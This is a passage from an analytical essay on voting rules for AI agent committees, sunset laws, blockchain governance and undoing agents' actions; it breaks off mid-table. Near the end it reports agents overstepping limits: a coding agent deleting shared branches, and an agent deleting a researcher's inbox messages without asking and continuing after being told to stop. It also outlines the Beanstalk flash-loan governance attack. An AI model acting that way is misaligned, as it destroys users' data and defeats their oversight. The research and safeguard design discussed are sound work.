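The votes went almost exactly as theory predicts. Across both versions, all 37 offers that helped everyone passed, and the losing group's representative vetoed all 83 that would have harmed it. This was partly because each voter could see what the offer and the fallback would pay its own group, and because Ali had chosen the Qwen model after checking that it could vote correctly. The proposers were much less reliable. The theories of agenda power described earlier assume that a proposer can tell which offers will pass, but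 these proposers made losing offers in 54 of 60 games without the aid. A proposer like this may take less from the other firms than theory predicts, but it may also cause more deadlock.

Telling each agent on the ballot how a decision affects its own principal therefore seems to work well, at least when the effects are known. This also fits the fishery results, where agents protected themselves most reliably when told on the ballot that they were at risk.

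### Why four copies of one model are not four votes

An agent can also vote wrongly because it misjudges the facts, and agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measures how often this happens, using 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models approved or rejected claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions, and the correct verdict was known in every case.

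They describe each agent's judgement as a mixture of a part that all the agents share and a part of its own. A correlation of 0 means that the agents share nothing, and 1 means that they always judge alike. When one model answered the same questions several times, the correlation averaged 0.84, with a median of 1.00. Taking the majority of three answers from the same model hardly reduced errors. For openly available models from different families, the average correlation was still about 0.6.

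Suppose an agent wrongly approves one bad proposal in five, and the group requires four agents to agree. Li and Hai's model then gives these results:

| Correlation | Typical of | Chance that all four approve a bad proposal | Independent votes that would filter equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully independent agents | 0.16% | 4 |
| 0.6 | Models from different families | 4.6% | 1.9 |
| 0.84 | One model voting repeatedly | 9.5% | 1.5 |
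| 1 | Exact copies | 20% | 1 |

Four agreeing copies of a model are no better than one, while four models from different families count as about two independent votes. Raising the voting threshold cannot help a committee of exact copies, because they all vote the same way, so requiring five votes out of five gives the same result as requiring three.

A larger committee does not solve the problem either. If *p* is the chance that one agent is right, *ρ* is the correlation and *F* is the standard normal distribution function, the error rate of a very large committee voting by simple majority approaches

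*F*(−*F*⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*).

If each agent is right 80% of the time and the correlation between agents is 0.6, adding more voters can lower the error rate from 20% to only about 14%, which removes less than a third of the errors. If the agents were independent, adding voters would bring the error rate down toward zero.

A unanimous yes may be weaker evidence that a proposal is good than a slightly smaller majority. This can happen if the agents' errors are more alike on bad proposals than on good ones. When one agent misses a flaw in a bad proposal, the others tend to miss it too, while a good proposal often loses a vote or two because individual agents make mistakes.

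Li and Hai also tested whether groups could choose better thresholds. They estimated each model's error rates from half of the questions and tested the thresholds on the other half. Simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by how harmful false approvals are relative to false rejections, as the theory of optimal thresholds suggests, reduced this to 52.50. Also accounting for the correlations reduced it to 50.77. A group that knows how harmful each kind of mistake is can therefore get most of the benefit without measuring correlations, though this result comes from questions with right answers.

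The five agents vote differently on the warehouse motions because their firms want different things, and they would do so even if they all ran on one model. Shared errors matter more when the agents estimate facts, such as the cost of undoing a step.

Shared errors could also affect agents that ratify results for their principals. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models vote on policies for 100 fictional Americans. The models either predicted each person's vote or judged what would be best for that person. On contested policies, Claude Sonnet's votes matched its own default opinion 57% of the time when it predicted people's votes and 72% when it gave most weight to their long-term interests. For GPT-4o, the figures were 63% and 83%. On questions where experts largely agree, giving most weight to long-term interests instead of predicting people's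 votes moved the models' votes towards the experts' view.

The people were fictional, so nobody can say which votes would have served them better. But if five firms asked agents running on one model to judge the long-term value of the firms' decisions, the agents' judgments might all lean the same way because they share a model. This is a reason for principals to cast the ratification vote themselves.

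### Repeated elections and fixed constitutions

Regular votes do not protect a minority that always loses them. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy in which language-model workers choose how many hours to work and a planner sets their taxes. It adds a yearly election in which the workers can keep the planner or choose a new one by majority vote. Each candidate publishes its reasoning and tax plan before the vote.

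In a society of three workers, two repeatedly installed each other as planner, and the third ended up about 25% worse off than them. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and total welfare jumped under good planners and drifted under poor ones. Karten and colleagues present only one run of each kind, both with a small model of eight billion parameters, so these outcomes are possible but may not be typical.

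In the warehouse the majority kept changing, but here the same two workers won every time and had no reason to stop. They would also have won a yearly majority vote to ratify their decisions. Requiring all three votes would have protected the third worker, but the group would then have needed a fallback for years when it could not agree on a planner.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) let agents vote on the rules themselves rather than on who would make the decisions. Groups of six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B played three games. Some groups had no constitution, some could amend theirs by majority vote every ten turns, and others followed a fixed constitution that the researchers had developed beforehand by trying many versions and keeping the best.

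In one of the games, each agent receives 10 tokens a round and chooses how many to put into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by a set number and shares it equally among the agents. The researchers had developed the fixed constitution for a multiplier of 1.5, and its rules were to contribute everything and punish agents that did not. They then lowered the multiplier without changing the constitution. The last three columns show each group's average score, which combines productivity, survival and harm.

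| Multiplier | Tokens each agent gets back if all contribute 10 | No constitution | Rules by vote | Fixed constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The fixed constitution performed best of the three at a multiplier of 1.5 and worst at 0.75, where it made agents pay 10 tokens to get back 7.5. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the multiplier and adapted to it. In a second game, about gathering resources on a grid, the fixed constitution again did best. In a trading game, neither kind of constitution made a clear difference.

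This experiment is a useful test of what a group risks by committing to a plan that doesn't account for some circumstance, although the researchers chose the plan and the agents never agreed to it. A rule to contribute only when the multiplier was above 1 might have avoided the problem. The researchers suggest starting with a constitution developed in advance and letting the agents amend it.

They also report that in 30 runs across the three games, agents who wrote their own rules never proposed paying to punish others. They attribute this to a reluctance to sanction fellow members. But only one of the three games, as they describe them, let agents pay to punish, and one group's rules did include a 5% penalty for low contributions. In Rehm's fishery, about a fifth of all proposals would have removed members, immediately or later, though agents rarely voted for such harsh sanctions.

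### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested expiry, commitment to a whole plan or periodic ratification among AI agents. In Rehm's experiment, laws stay in force until the agents change them, and in Karten's, the workers never vote on whether to reverse what past planners did.

The closest work concerns contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that agents that negotiate and sign agreements in a bargaining task do poorly when their positions are unequal. In *CoopEval* (2026), agents facing a conflict between private and shared interests each design a contract, or a mediator that can act for them. They then choose one design by approval voting, in which each agent may support several. These agents commit to how they will play a game, whereas the warehouse firms would have to commit to the results of a series of votes.

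*AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of government for AI agents, notes that an earlier comparison of voting rules used agents that always voted honestly on fixed questions, and did not include repeated games with money at stake. According to Rehm, *AgentCity* reports no completed evaluation of its own design.

The warehouse motions would make a good first test for AI agents, as for people, because the theory predicts different results for agents that look ahead and agents that consider only the current motion. The table shows the predicted total for all five firms if undoing a decision costs nothing.

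| Rule | Agents look ahead | Agents consider one motion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes for each motion | −10 | −10 |
| The same, then a final vote against the original arrangement | −2 | 0 |
| Four votes for each motion | 0 | 0 |
| A binding plan to pass nothing, if all five agree to it at the start | 0 | −10 |

Ratification should work better with short-sighted agents, because agents that look ahead let one harmful motion through. A binding plan works less well with short-sighted agents, because agents 1, 2 and 3 will refuse it if they think only about motion 1. Two further versions could pay the firms every month and let motions expire either one by one or as a block.

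The experiment would also need some useful motions, because otherwise a rule that blocks everything would look perfect. One motion should have a delayed effect, to test whether agents miss it as they did in the fishery. Some ballots should show only the current motion, and others should show each firm's running total. Groups whose agents all run on one model should face the same votes as groups whose agents run on several. In some runs, people should act as the principals and cast the final vote.

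The experiment would need about 70 runs under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 52.5% to 75%, or about 105 after correcting for six comparisons. Rehm's fishery experiment had 40 under each rule. With four rules and 25 votes in each run, 105 runs per rule would produce roughly 10,500 votes on motions, about 6% of the number that Li and Hai collected.

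## The record of legislatures and code-run organisations

Nobody seems to have tested expiry on AI agents, but US states have applied it to their own agencies since 1976, when Colorado passed the first state sunset law. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) reports that by 2014 only three states had never had such a law, although five others had repealed theirs. Some states review every agency, while others review only licensing boards or bodies the legislature picks.

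### How Texas reviews its agencies

Under Texas law, most agencies under review close on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, usually for another 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the steps. The agency first evaluates itself. The commission's staff then study it, collect public comments and publish recommendations. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on what to recommend. The legislature makes the final decision. If it passes no bill, the agency has up to a year to wind down, or its work moves to another agency.

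Each agency therefore expires separately, an arrangement that changed nothing in the warehouse. Texas agencies also usually survive. Since 1977 the state has completed 603 reviews, abolished 42 agencies and programmes, and merged 54. Baugus and Bose counted the results in 11 states, mostly for a few recent years:

| State | Reviews | Boards or laws ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
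| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| Hawaii, Nevada, Oklahoma and Washington | 57 | 8 | 14% |

Ohio raises the overall share to 21%, because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, it is about 11%.

An agency's work may continue after the agency closes. In 2025 the Texas legislature let the state's Lottery Commission expire by passing neither of the bills that would have renewed it. But the legislature passed another law moving the lottery to the Department of Licensing and Regulation. A review a few years earlier had found that department already overstretched by decades of taking on new and troubled programmes.

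Reviews change agencies more often than they close them. The Texas commission says that 80% of its proposed changes to the law have passed since 2001. One review found that the state's alcohol laws had hardly changed since 1935, and led the legislature to cut the types of licence and permit from 75 to 36. In Baugus and Bose's informal sample of 15 reviews from several states, seven led to renewal with significant changes and five to renewal without them. The early record may have been worse. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a thesis, says that legislatures "simply rubber-stamped" most early sunset laws for extension.

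The threat of closure does not always apply, either. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) notes that the state could not have abolished nine of the 12 bodies the commission reviewed. Any improvements at those nine came from the review alone.

Baugus and Bose estimate that a thorough review of one board takes several hundred to several thousand hours. Texas reviews about 11 agencies a year, so at 1,000 hours each it would need five or six people working full time. The warehouse firms could not review their agents' decisions this closely if the agents voted every hour.

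### Savings, growth and the states that chose sunsets

The Texas Sunset Commission estimates that its reviews have saved $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on them. Its older estimate, for 1982 to 2013, was $25 per dollar. The ratio may have fallen because early reviews caught the most obvious waste, although the two estimates also start in different years.

The older estimate used fiscal notes, which are forecasts of what a bill will cost or save, and the recent savings figures are also forecasts. In 2025 the commission expected net savings of $135 million over five years. More than $147 million of the gross savings depended on prisons placing inmates in rehabilitation programmes faster, as a new law required. If prisons do not speed up placements, the 2025 changes will cost the state about $12 million. Forecasts also cannot show whether the legislature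 would have made the same changes without a sunset date.

Comparing states avoids relying on the forecasts but introduces other problems. According to Baugus and Bose, Jonathan Waller found that states with sunset laws spend slightly less than other states, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Baugus and Bose suggest that inefficient states may have been more likely to adopt sunset laws and may then have caught up with the rest. If so, similar spending today could hide a real effect.

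Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt claim a far larger benefit in a newer study. Quandt reports in a summary for the Archbridge Institute that adopting sunset laws is associated with a rise of about 27% in a state's output per person within ten years. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes the study's two methods, which use data from 1963 to 2022. One compares changes in states that had adopted sunset laws with changes in states that had not yet adopted them. The other compares each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states.

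A rise of 27% in ten years would require about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, which would more than double the usual American rate. Reviewing state agencies seems unlikely to have such a large effect. Adopters included the oil-producing states of Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming, and the steep rise in oil prices in the 1970s may explain part of the apparent benefit. Quandt reports that the average effect became much smaller when he and Jones left out states without a good match, and that some groups of adopters had negative estimates. He works for the Cicero Institute, which calls the study the most rigorous test so far.

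States choose whether to adopt sunset laws, and a legislature that wants a smaller government may adopt one while also cutting budgets in other ways, which makes it hard to separate the law's effect from that of the other cuts. The same problem affects evidence from any organisation that writes its own rules, because the circumstances that lead it to choose a safeguard may also affect how well it does afterwards.

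A trial could separate the two. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes a pilot study of regular cost-benefit reviews for major federal regulations. If officials randomly chose which regulations to review, it would be much easier to attribute later differences between reviewed and unreviewed regulations to the reviews.

### The dispute over temporary laws

The argument for temporary laws is older than the state sunset movement. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton argued that this would force Congress to reconsider the army regularly and give opponents a chance to warn the public. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) also describes a debate in the first Congress over a tax on imports. Some members saw no need for an expiry date because a later Congress could repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president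 or either house could block a repeal. With an expiry date, any of them could instead block a renewal.

Gersen argues that temporary laws improve decisions because legislators can see how a policy works before they vote on it again. He thinks this is most useful for newly recognised risks, when legislators know little at the first vote. His main example is the legislation that followed the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Congress renewed most of the temporary parts of the USA PATRIOT Act in March 2006, after a three-month extension, but it had let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. These cases show that Congress does not renew every temporary law, but they do not show that it had better information when it voted again. Gersen acknowledges that temporary laws may be easier to pass initially and may receive less scrutiny at renewal.

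In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar replies that expiry dates help Congress evade its own budget rules. In the early 1990s, fewer than two dozen federal tax provisions had expiry dates. A list covering 2009 to 2020 contained 251.

Suppose a tax cut loses the government $10 billion a year, and Congress counts costs over the next ten years. A permanent cut counts as $100 billion, but a two-year cut counts as only $20 billion, even if Congress later renews it four times and the total loss reaches $100 billion. Supporters of temporary laws say Congress counts the full cost in the end, because each renewal adds another $20 billion. Kysar points out that this depends on the baseline. If the official forecast already assumes that the tax cut will continue, renewing it appears to cost nothing. The warehouse firms made the same mistake when they compared each motion with the previous step.

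Kysar also argues that a repeated threat of expiry lets members of Congress extract more from interest groups that want a renewal. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which wants smaller government, complains that must-pass sunset bills have helped special interests enlarge government. Public interest in a review can be hard to interpret, though. According to the Texas Comptroller, a review of the state's health department drew about 2,500 comments on proposals to drop or move the licensing of several occupations. The commenters may have been giving legislators useful information, protecting their licences, or both.

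Gersen and Kysar disagree less about trials and emergencies. Gersen wants a presumption in favour of temporary laws for new risks, while Kysar would weaken her presumption against them for emergencies and experiments. The warehouse firms could follow both by putting an expiry date on a trial of a new delivery schedule, but not on routine decisions they would renew only out of habit.

### Asking voters about a new constitution

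Fourteen US states regularly ask their voters whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution, without waiting for the legislature to propose one. Ballotpedia's *Mandatory vote about holding a statewide constitutional convention* lists five states that ask every ten years, one (Michigan) that asks every 16, and eight that ask every 20. *The Development of the Periodic State Constitutional Convention Referendum Since America’s Founding* (2025) explains that voters get up to three votes. They decide whether to hold a convention, then elect its delegates, then accept or reject its proposals.

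The last of these questions to produce a convention was Rhode Island's in 1984. Rhode Island voters rejected another convention in 2024, and New York voters rejected one in 2017. Michigan voters rejected one in 1978, 1994, 2010 and November 2026. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) gives the 2026 result as 75.6% against, with 16% of the votes counted.

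These refusals are puzzling in theory, because voters could still reject a convention's proposals in the final vote. The main loss would then be the cost of the convention, which Michigan's Senate Fiscal Agency put at $10.2 million, or about a dollar per resident, according to CBS News' *Michigan Proposal 1 asks whether voters want a state constitutional convention* (2026).

One explanation is that voters are content with what they have. In Michigan, opponents argued that the 1963 constitution had adapted well to changing conditions. They also feared that lobbyists would use a convention to undo amendments that voters had approved separately. A majority would still have to approve the whole package, but it might accept the loss of those amendments to get other changes. Newsday's *Constitutional convention voted down* reports that unions, environmental groups, Planned Parenthood and officials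 of both main parties opposed a convention in New York. Many groups wanted to protect something in the existing constitution.

The other explanation is that many voters pay little attention and say no when unsure. A poll on 1 October 2026, reported in CBS News' *Michigan voters oppose constitutional convention by nearly 2 to 1*, found 51% of likely voters against a convention and 26% in favour, leaving 23% uncommitted. If the early count is representative, nearly all the uncommitted people who voted must have chosen no. J. H. Snider, who campaigns for periodic convention votes, blames some refusals on misleading campaigns, opponents' money and a biased official voter guide in Rhode Island. concon.info lists his articles.

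Consent seems the better explanation in Michigan, since twice as many people opposed a convention as supported it even before the uncommitted voters decided. Michigan's voters would not open the whole constitution to revision, but they were willing to make a specific change. On the same day, they approved limits on political donations from utilities and government contractors, with 82.2% in favour in an early count.

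Election rules can also give inattention the same effect as a no vote. According to concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present*, disputes over how to count a majority have arisen in Hawaii and Maryland. Suppose 45 people vote yes to a convention, 40 vote no and 15 leave the question blank. The proposal passes if only yes and no votes count, but fails if it needs a majority of everyone who voted in the election.

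A legislature may even refuse to hold a required vote. Oklahoma last held one of these votes in 1970. Its constitution required another in 1990, but the legislature never held it. In 1994 the voters refused to remove the requirement, and the legislature still did not hold the vote. The warehouse firms could have the same problem if they rely on their agents to schedule a ratification vote.

A convention vote also differs from ratification because voters compare a constitution they know with one that nobody has written yet. The refusal by Michigan's voters therefore does not show whether they would have preferred the constitution as it stood in 1963, before its later amendments. The warehouse firms would learn more if they named the baseline in their question.

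### Thresholds that fall during a vote

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Some groups use blockchains to make decisions about shared money and software. Members usually have votes in proportion to the digital tokens they hold, and software carries out whatever passes. Because no official checks a decision between the vote and the payment, these groups have to write their safeguards into the software.

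Polkadot, one of the largest such groups, uses a system called OpenGov. A proposal has up to 28 days to reach the required levels of approval, which is the share of votes cast that are in favour, and support, which is the share of all eligible tokens that back the proposal. Both requirements start high and fall over time. A proposal must keep meeting them for a set period before it passes, and the software acts on it after a further delay.

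For example, suppose the approval requirement falls steadily from 100% to 50% over 28 days, and the support requirement from 50% to zero. A proposal with 90% approval and 35% support meets both by day 9. A proposal with 80% approval but 10% support does not meet both until day 23. Popular proposals can therefore pass early, while those with few votes stay open longer.

OpenGov also has different requirements for different types of decision. The software limits what each type can do, so a proposal filed as a small payment cannot release a large sum. This partly solves the problem of agents mislabelling their motions, though a member could still try to split a large payment into several small ones, as the purchasing agent did.

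Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, ask when a group should stop waiting for more votes. They assume that the group wants whatever most of its members prefer, that votes arrive in random order, and that waiting has a downside. They also assume that, before voting starts, every possible split between supporters and opponents is equally likely.

Their formula for predicting the remaining votes gives the results below for a group of nine:

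| Votes so far | Lead | Chance that most of the nine oppose the leading side |
|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | 2 | 8.3% |
| 3–1 | 2 | 10.3% |
| 4–2 | 2 | 8.3% |
| 5–3 | 2 | 0% |
| 3–0 | 3 | 2.4% |
| 4–1 | 3 | 2.4% |

If the group accepts a 5% chance of error, a lead of three votes is enough at any point, but a lead of two is enough only once one side has five votes. The rule therefore implies a minimum turnout of three. In the full model, the required lead also shrinks as the deadline approaches, because there is less to gain by waiting.

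Bhatt and colleagues used the first half of several hundred Polkadot referendums to estimate how votes arrive, then tested their rule on the second half. With a 2% error tolerance, the rule would have decided the median referendum on day 11, saving 15 days. Its decision differed from the result at the deadline in fewer than 2% of cases. Gehrlein and Valkanova work for Parity Technologies, which develops Polkadot's software.

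The test measures how well early votes predict later ones, not whether the decisions were good. The rule would approve the five warehouse motions, since each has real majority support. It could also go wrong if opponents deliberately voted late, or if members changed when they voted because the rule had changed. Bhatt and colleagues expect this second problem to be small, because OpenGov's requirements already change during a vote. They note that Arbitrum, another blockchain group, addresses late voting in its security council elections by gradually reducing the weight of votes to zero at the deadline.

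A low average error rate is also less reassuring when decisions differ greatly in importance. If 2 referendums in 100 go wrong and one of them empties the treasury, that loss outweighs the days saved on the other 98. When a decision could do that much damage, members may need the extra 15 days to look for problems.

### The Beanstalk loss

Beanstalk, a blockchain project that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar, lost about $182 million in April 2022 despite having a supermajority rule. Under its emergency procedure, the software would immediately carry out any proposal that was at least a day old and had two thirds of the voting power behind it.

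The attacker submitted a proposal to send Beanstalk's funds to the attacker. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower has to repay them within the same transaction. Depositing this money in Beanstalk immediately gave the attacker more than two thirds of the votes. In that same transaction, the attacker passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans.

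A higher threshold would have made the attack harder but not impossible. To control two thirds of the votes, an attacker needs twice as much voting power as everyone else combined. A four-fifths rule raises this to four times, and a nine-tenths rule to nine times. Flash loans are cheap, so the main limit is how much money is available to borrow.

Beanstalk had a one-day delay before the vote but none between the vote and the action. Members could have read the proposal during that day, but they could not have seen the votes that would pass it, because the attacker had not yet borrowed them. An execution delay, after the vote, would have given members time to respond. They would also have needed a way to cancel the proposal or withdraw their own money, because otherwise the software would have carried out the same theft a few days later. Counting only tokens that members held when the proposal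 appeared would have excluded the borrowed votes.

Some groups give a small committee an emergency veto, so it can cancel a proposal during the delay but cannot pass one. Han and Boyle's proposal for AI systems divides power in a similar way. The veto works only if the committee is watching, and the committee may also block proposals it merely dislikes. Delays also cause a problem when a proposal repairs a security flaw, because anyone who reads the proposal can exploit the flaw before the repair takes effect. Groups therefore have some reason to want an emergency procedure like Beanstalk's, despite its risk.

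Beanstalk is well known because it failed, so it is weak evidence of how often such rules fail. It does show that a supermajority protects members only if the votes belong to people with something to lose. The warehouse firms have one vote each, so nobody can borrow a majority. But if four of their agents run on the same model, a message that misleads one may mislead all four, and its sender would then control enough votes to approve demolishing the loading dock.

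### AI agents as voters

There seems to be no published count of the votes AI agents cast in blockchain groups. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, reviewed 118 academic papers and 20 industry projects on AI agents and blockchains, and found only isolated work on agents taking part in governance. Common standards are also at an early stage, as only two of the 13 technical standards for the Ethereum blockchain that deal directly with AI agents were final. A December 2024 estimate valued blockchain-based AI agents at $8.6 billion, but this market value does not measure how often they vote.

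Xia and colleagues also point out that developers can prove that a simple rule-following program meets its specification, but cannot yet do this for a large language model. A member who lets a model vote with their tokens must therefore rely on testing the model and checking its past votes.

If agents begin to cast most of the votes, rules designed around human voting habits may stop working as intended. Bhatt and colleagues' rule saves time because people's votes arrive over many days. Agents could all vote within a minute of seeing a proposal, and the rule would produce a decision before any principal had read the proposal. A group using such a rule would need to delay execution long enough for people to read the proposal and cancel it.

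## What deployed AI agents can undo, and what their reviewers approve

If people cancel a decision before an agent carries it out, there is nothing to undo. Once the agent has acted, recovery depends on what somebody saved beforehand and on whom the action has reached. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. They found more research on storing and retrieving this information than on recovering from errors in it. They call rollback (returning a system to an earlier state) the rarest capability.

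### Restoring a saved state

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves a checkpoint each time an agent makes a decision. The checkpoint holds the files in the agent's workspace and its context, the text the model works from, including its instructions and earlier results. An agent that gets stuck can choose a checkpoint to return to. The software then restores the files and context and adds the agent's note on what it learned from the failed attempt.

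In a test of GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, agents that could only continue from their current state completed 62.2% of the tasks, compared with 87.8% for agents that could rewind. The researchers also continued each of 50 failed runs both ways from identical copies. Continuing from the current state rescued 4 runs, and rewinding rescued 15.

Restoring only part of the checkpoint works much worse. When the software restored the context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, worse than never rewinding. The context then described an earlier stage of the work, while the files still contained changes the agent had abandoned.

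In one task, an agent had to repair an astronomy software library and catalogue its test files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. The agent ran the catalogue tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. An agent that could not rewind made new damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals. Restarting from scratch restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. The agent that could rewind went back to just before the mistake, kept its repairs and completed the task.

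The tests probably overstate the benefit of rewinding, because the agents learned from an automatic checker which requirement they had failed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. The software restores only files in the workspace, so it cannot undo network requests or anything an agent has done through an outside service.

### Undoing a booking, a payment and an email

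Suppose three of the warehouse agents arrange cold storage for a customer. One marks bay 3 as reserved in the shared database. Another pays a refrigeration contractor a $2,000 deposit. The third emails the customer that the goods can arrive on Monday. The contractor then reports that the floor cannot support the cooling unit.

One way to undo such a task is compensation, in which a further action cancels or makes up for each step. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this method for databases in 1987. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarises two systems that apply it to language-model agents. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order if the workflow fails. STRATUS, which manages cloud computing systems, records its agents' actions, and an undo agent can reverse them, depending on a measure of how severe the system's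 problems are.

The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the agents released bay 3 first, another firm could take it while the customer still expected to use it. In reverse order, the agents would do the following:

| Step to undo | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the customer | Send a correction | The customer has already hired a lorry for Monday |
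| Deposit of $2,000 | Ask for a refund | The contractor keeps a $200 fee |
| Reservation of bay 3 | Mark the bay as free | Other customers have gone elsewhere |

The agents fully control only the reservation. Zhai and colleagues class a settled payment as irreversible, but it becomes compensable if the contractor has agreed to give refunds. The firms can therefore make a payment easier to undo by negotiating refund terms before they pay.

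Restoring an old copy of the database would also remove the reservation, but it would discard other firms' later work, such as a new reservation of bay 4, just as going back to the point before motion 2 would. In tests with text files, Waghmare and Sufi (2026, *Can You Undo It?*) found that restoring a whole saved file likewise erased other people's later edits. Merging the saved and current versions preserved edits in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Changing only the entry for bay 3 would be safer for the warehouse.

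Rewinding the agents themselves could cause a second payment, because if the software returns the paying agent to a checkpoint before the deposit, its context no longer includes that payment. Waghmare and Sufi describe a system, ACRFence, that records irreversible effects and restricts what agents can retry after a restore. Other agents may also have stored notes that bay 3 is taken. Ding and colleagues warn that information agents derived from a record can remain after the record is deleted.

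The firms could avoid most of these difficulties by having the agents reserve the bay, wait for the contractor to inspect the floor, and only then pay and send the email. The drawback is that bay 3 would stand empty during the inspection.

### Checking actions in advance

POLAR, the software that Kang and colleagues built, looks for a way to undo an action before allowing it. A person first lists what would reverse each type of action and how much the reversal would lose. POLAR uses this list to give each step a score from 0 to 1, and a sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The reservation might score 1, the payment 0.9 if a refund loses a tenth of the money, and the email 0. The whole booking would then score 0 and fall below the threshold of 0.8.

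The researchers tested POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores, which run from 0 to 1, improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the airline tests, four models' scores rose by between 0.11 and 0.18. In the retail tests, scores fell by as much as 0.24, possibly because POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may have been entitled to.

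Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test, a version of POLAR that blocked nearly every change raised one model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, so stopping a weak agent from acting may have been enough to produce the gain. The scores also measure how well agents completed their tasks, not how much harm POLAR prevented.

Waghmare and Sufi instead sort actions into five classes, from R0 for actions that change nothing to R4 for those with the least chance of recovery. R4 includes anything an agent deliberately sends to outsiders and any action the software does not recognise. An action belongs in R1, the class for exact restoration, only if somebody has a full record of the earlier state, whoever undoes the action already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

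They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use. Of these, 333 only read information. Of the 203 that change something, only 31 (about 15%) let the user restore the previous state exactly, and 115 belong in R4.

Nobody knows how accurate these labels are. They differ from labels based on the tool developers' own descriptions for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. Sufi also rated 148 of the tools and matched the original label for only 75. Most of Sufi's other 73 ratings were more cautious than the original labels. An AI system had proposed 139 of the 148 ratings and Sufi approved them in batches, so this review was not independent. The software passed all 738 tests of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the tests show only that it follows them.

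Their recovery experiments showed that a Git commit, which records a new version of a project's files, is not always exactly reversible, although the original classification treats it that way. If someone makes the commit while merging two lines of work, the documented undo procedure does not bring back the unfinished merge.

The same software can take an agent's earlier actions into account, which any check for compositional policy violations must do. Once an agent has read some data, the software treats any later action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi applied this rule to recordings of agents under attack. It would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 cases where they could identify one. A rule that required approval before any change would have caught 18 of these. Catching the other 11 depended on treating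 a website visit as a possible leak. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, taking earlier actions into account would have added only nine approval requests to the existing 1,895.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how agents used their tools in 998,481 actions. Other companies had built the agents on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude itself classified the actions and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It also found signs of human involvement in 73%, although Anthropic says Claude tends to overestimate this.

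The 0.8% describes single actions, because the company could not link them into complete tasks. If every action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 50 actions would have a 33% chance of including at least one irreversible action, and a task with 200 would have an 80% chance. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, with several in some tasks and none in many others. Nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where people can usually return to an earlier version of a file. The share of irreversible actions could be higher in sales or finance.

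Even software teams can lose work when an agent deletes it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project). The agent deleted branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The company doesn't report whether anyone recovered the deleted branches. A colleague's computer might still have held a copy, but the team couldn't have relied on that.

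Interrupting an agent does not always work either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how an AI safety researcher told an agent to ask before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and continued after she told it to stop.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Many agents ask a person for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. They might do so because nearly all the commands are safe, or because they have stopped reading them. The approval rate cannot separate these explanations. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous:

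| Reviewer | Dangerous commands rejected | Safe commands rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
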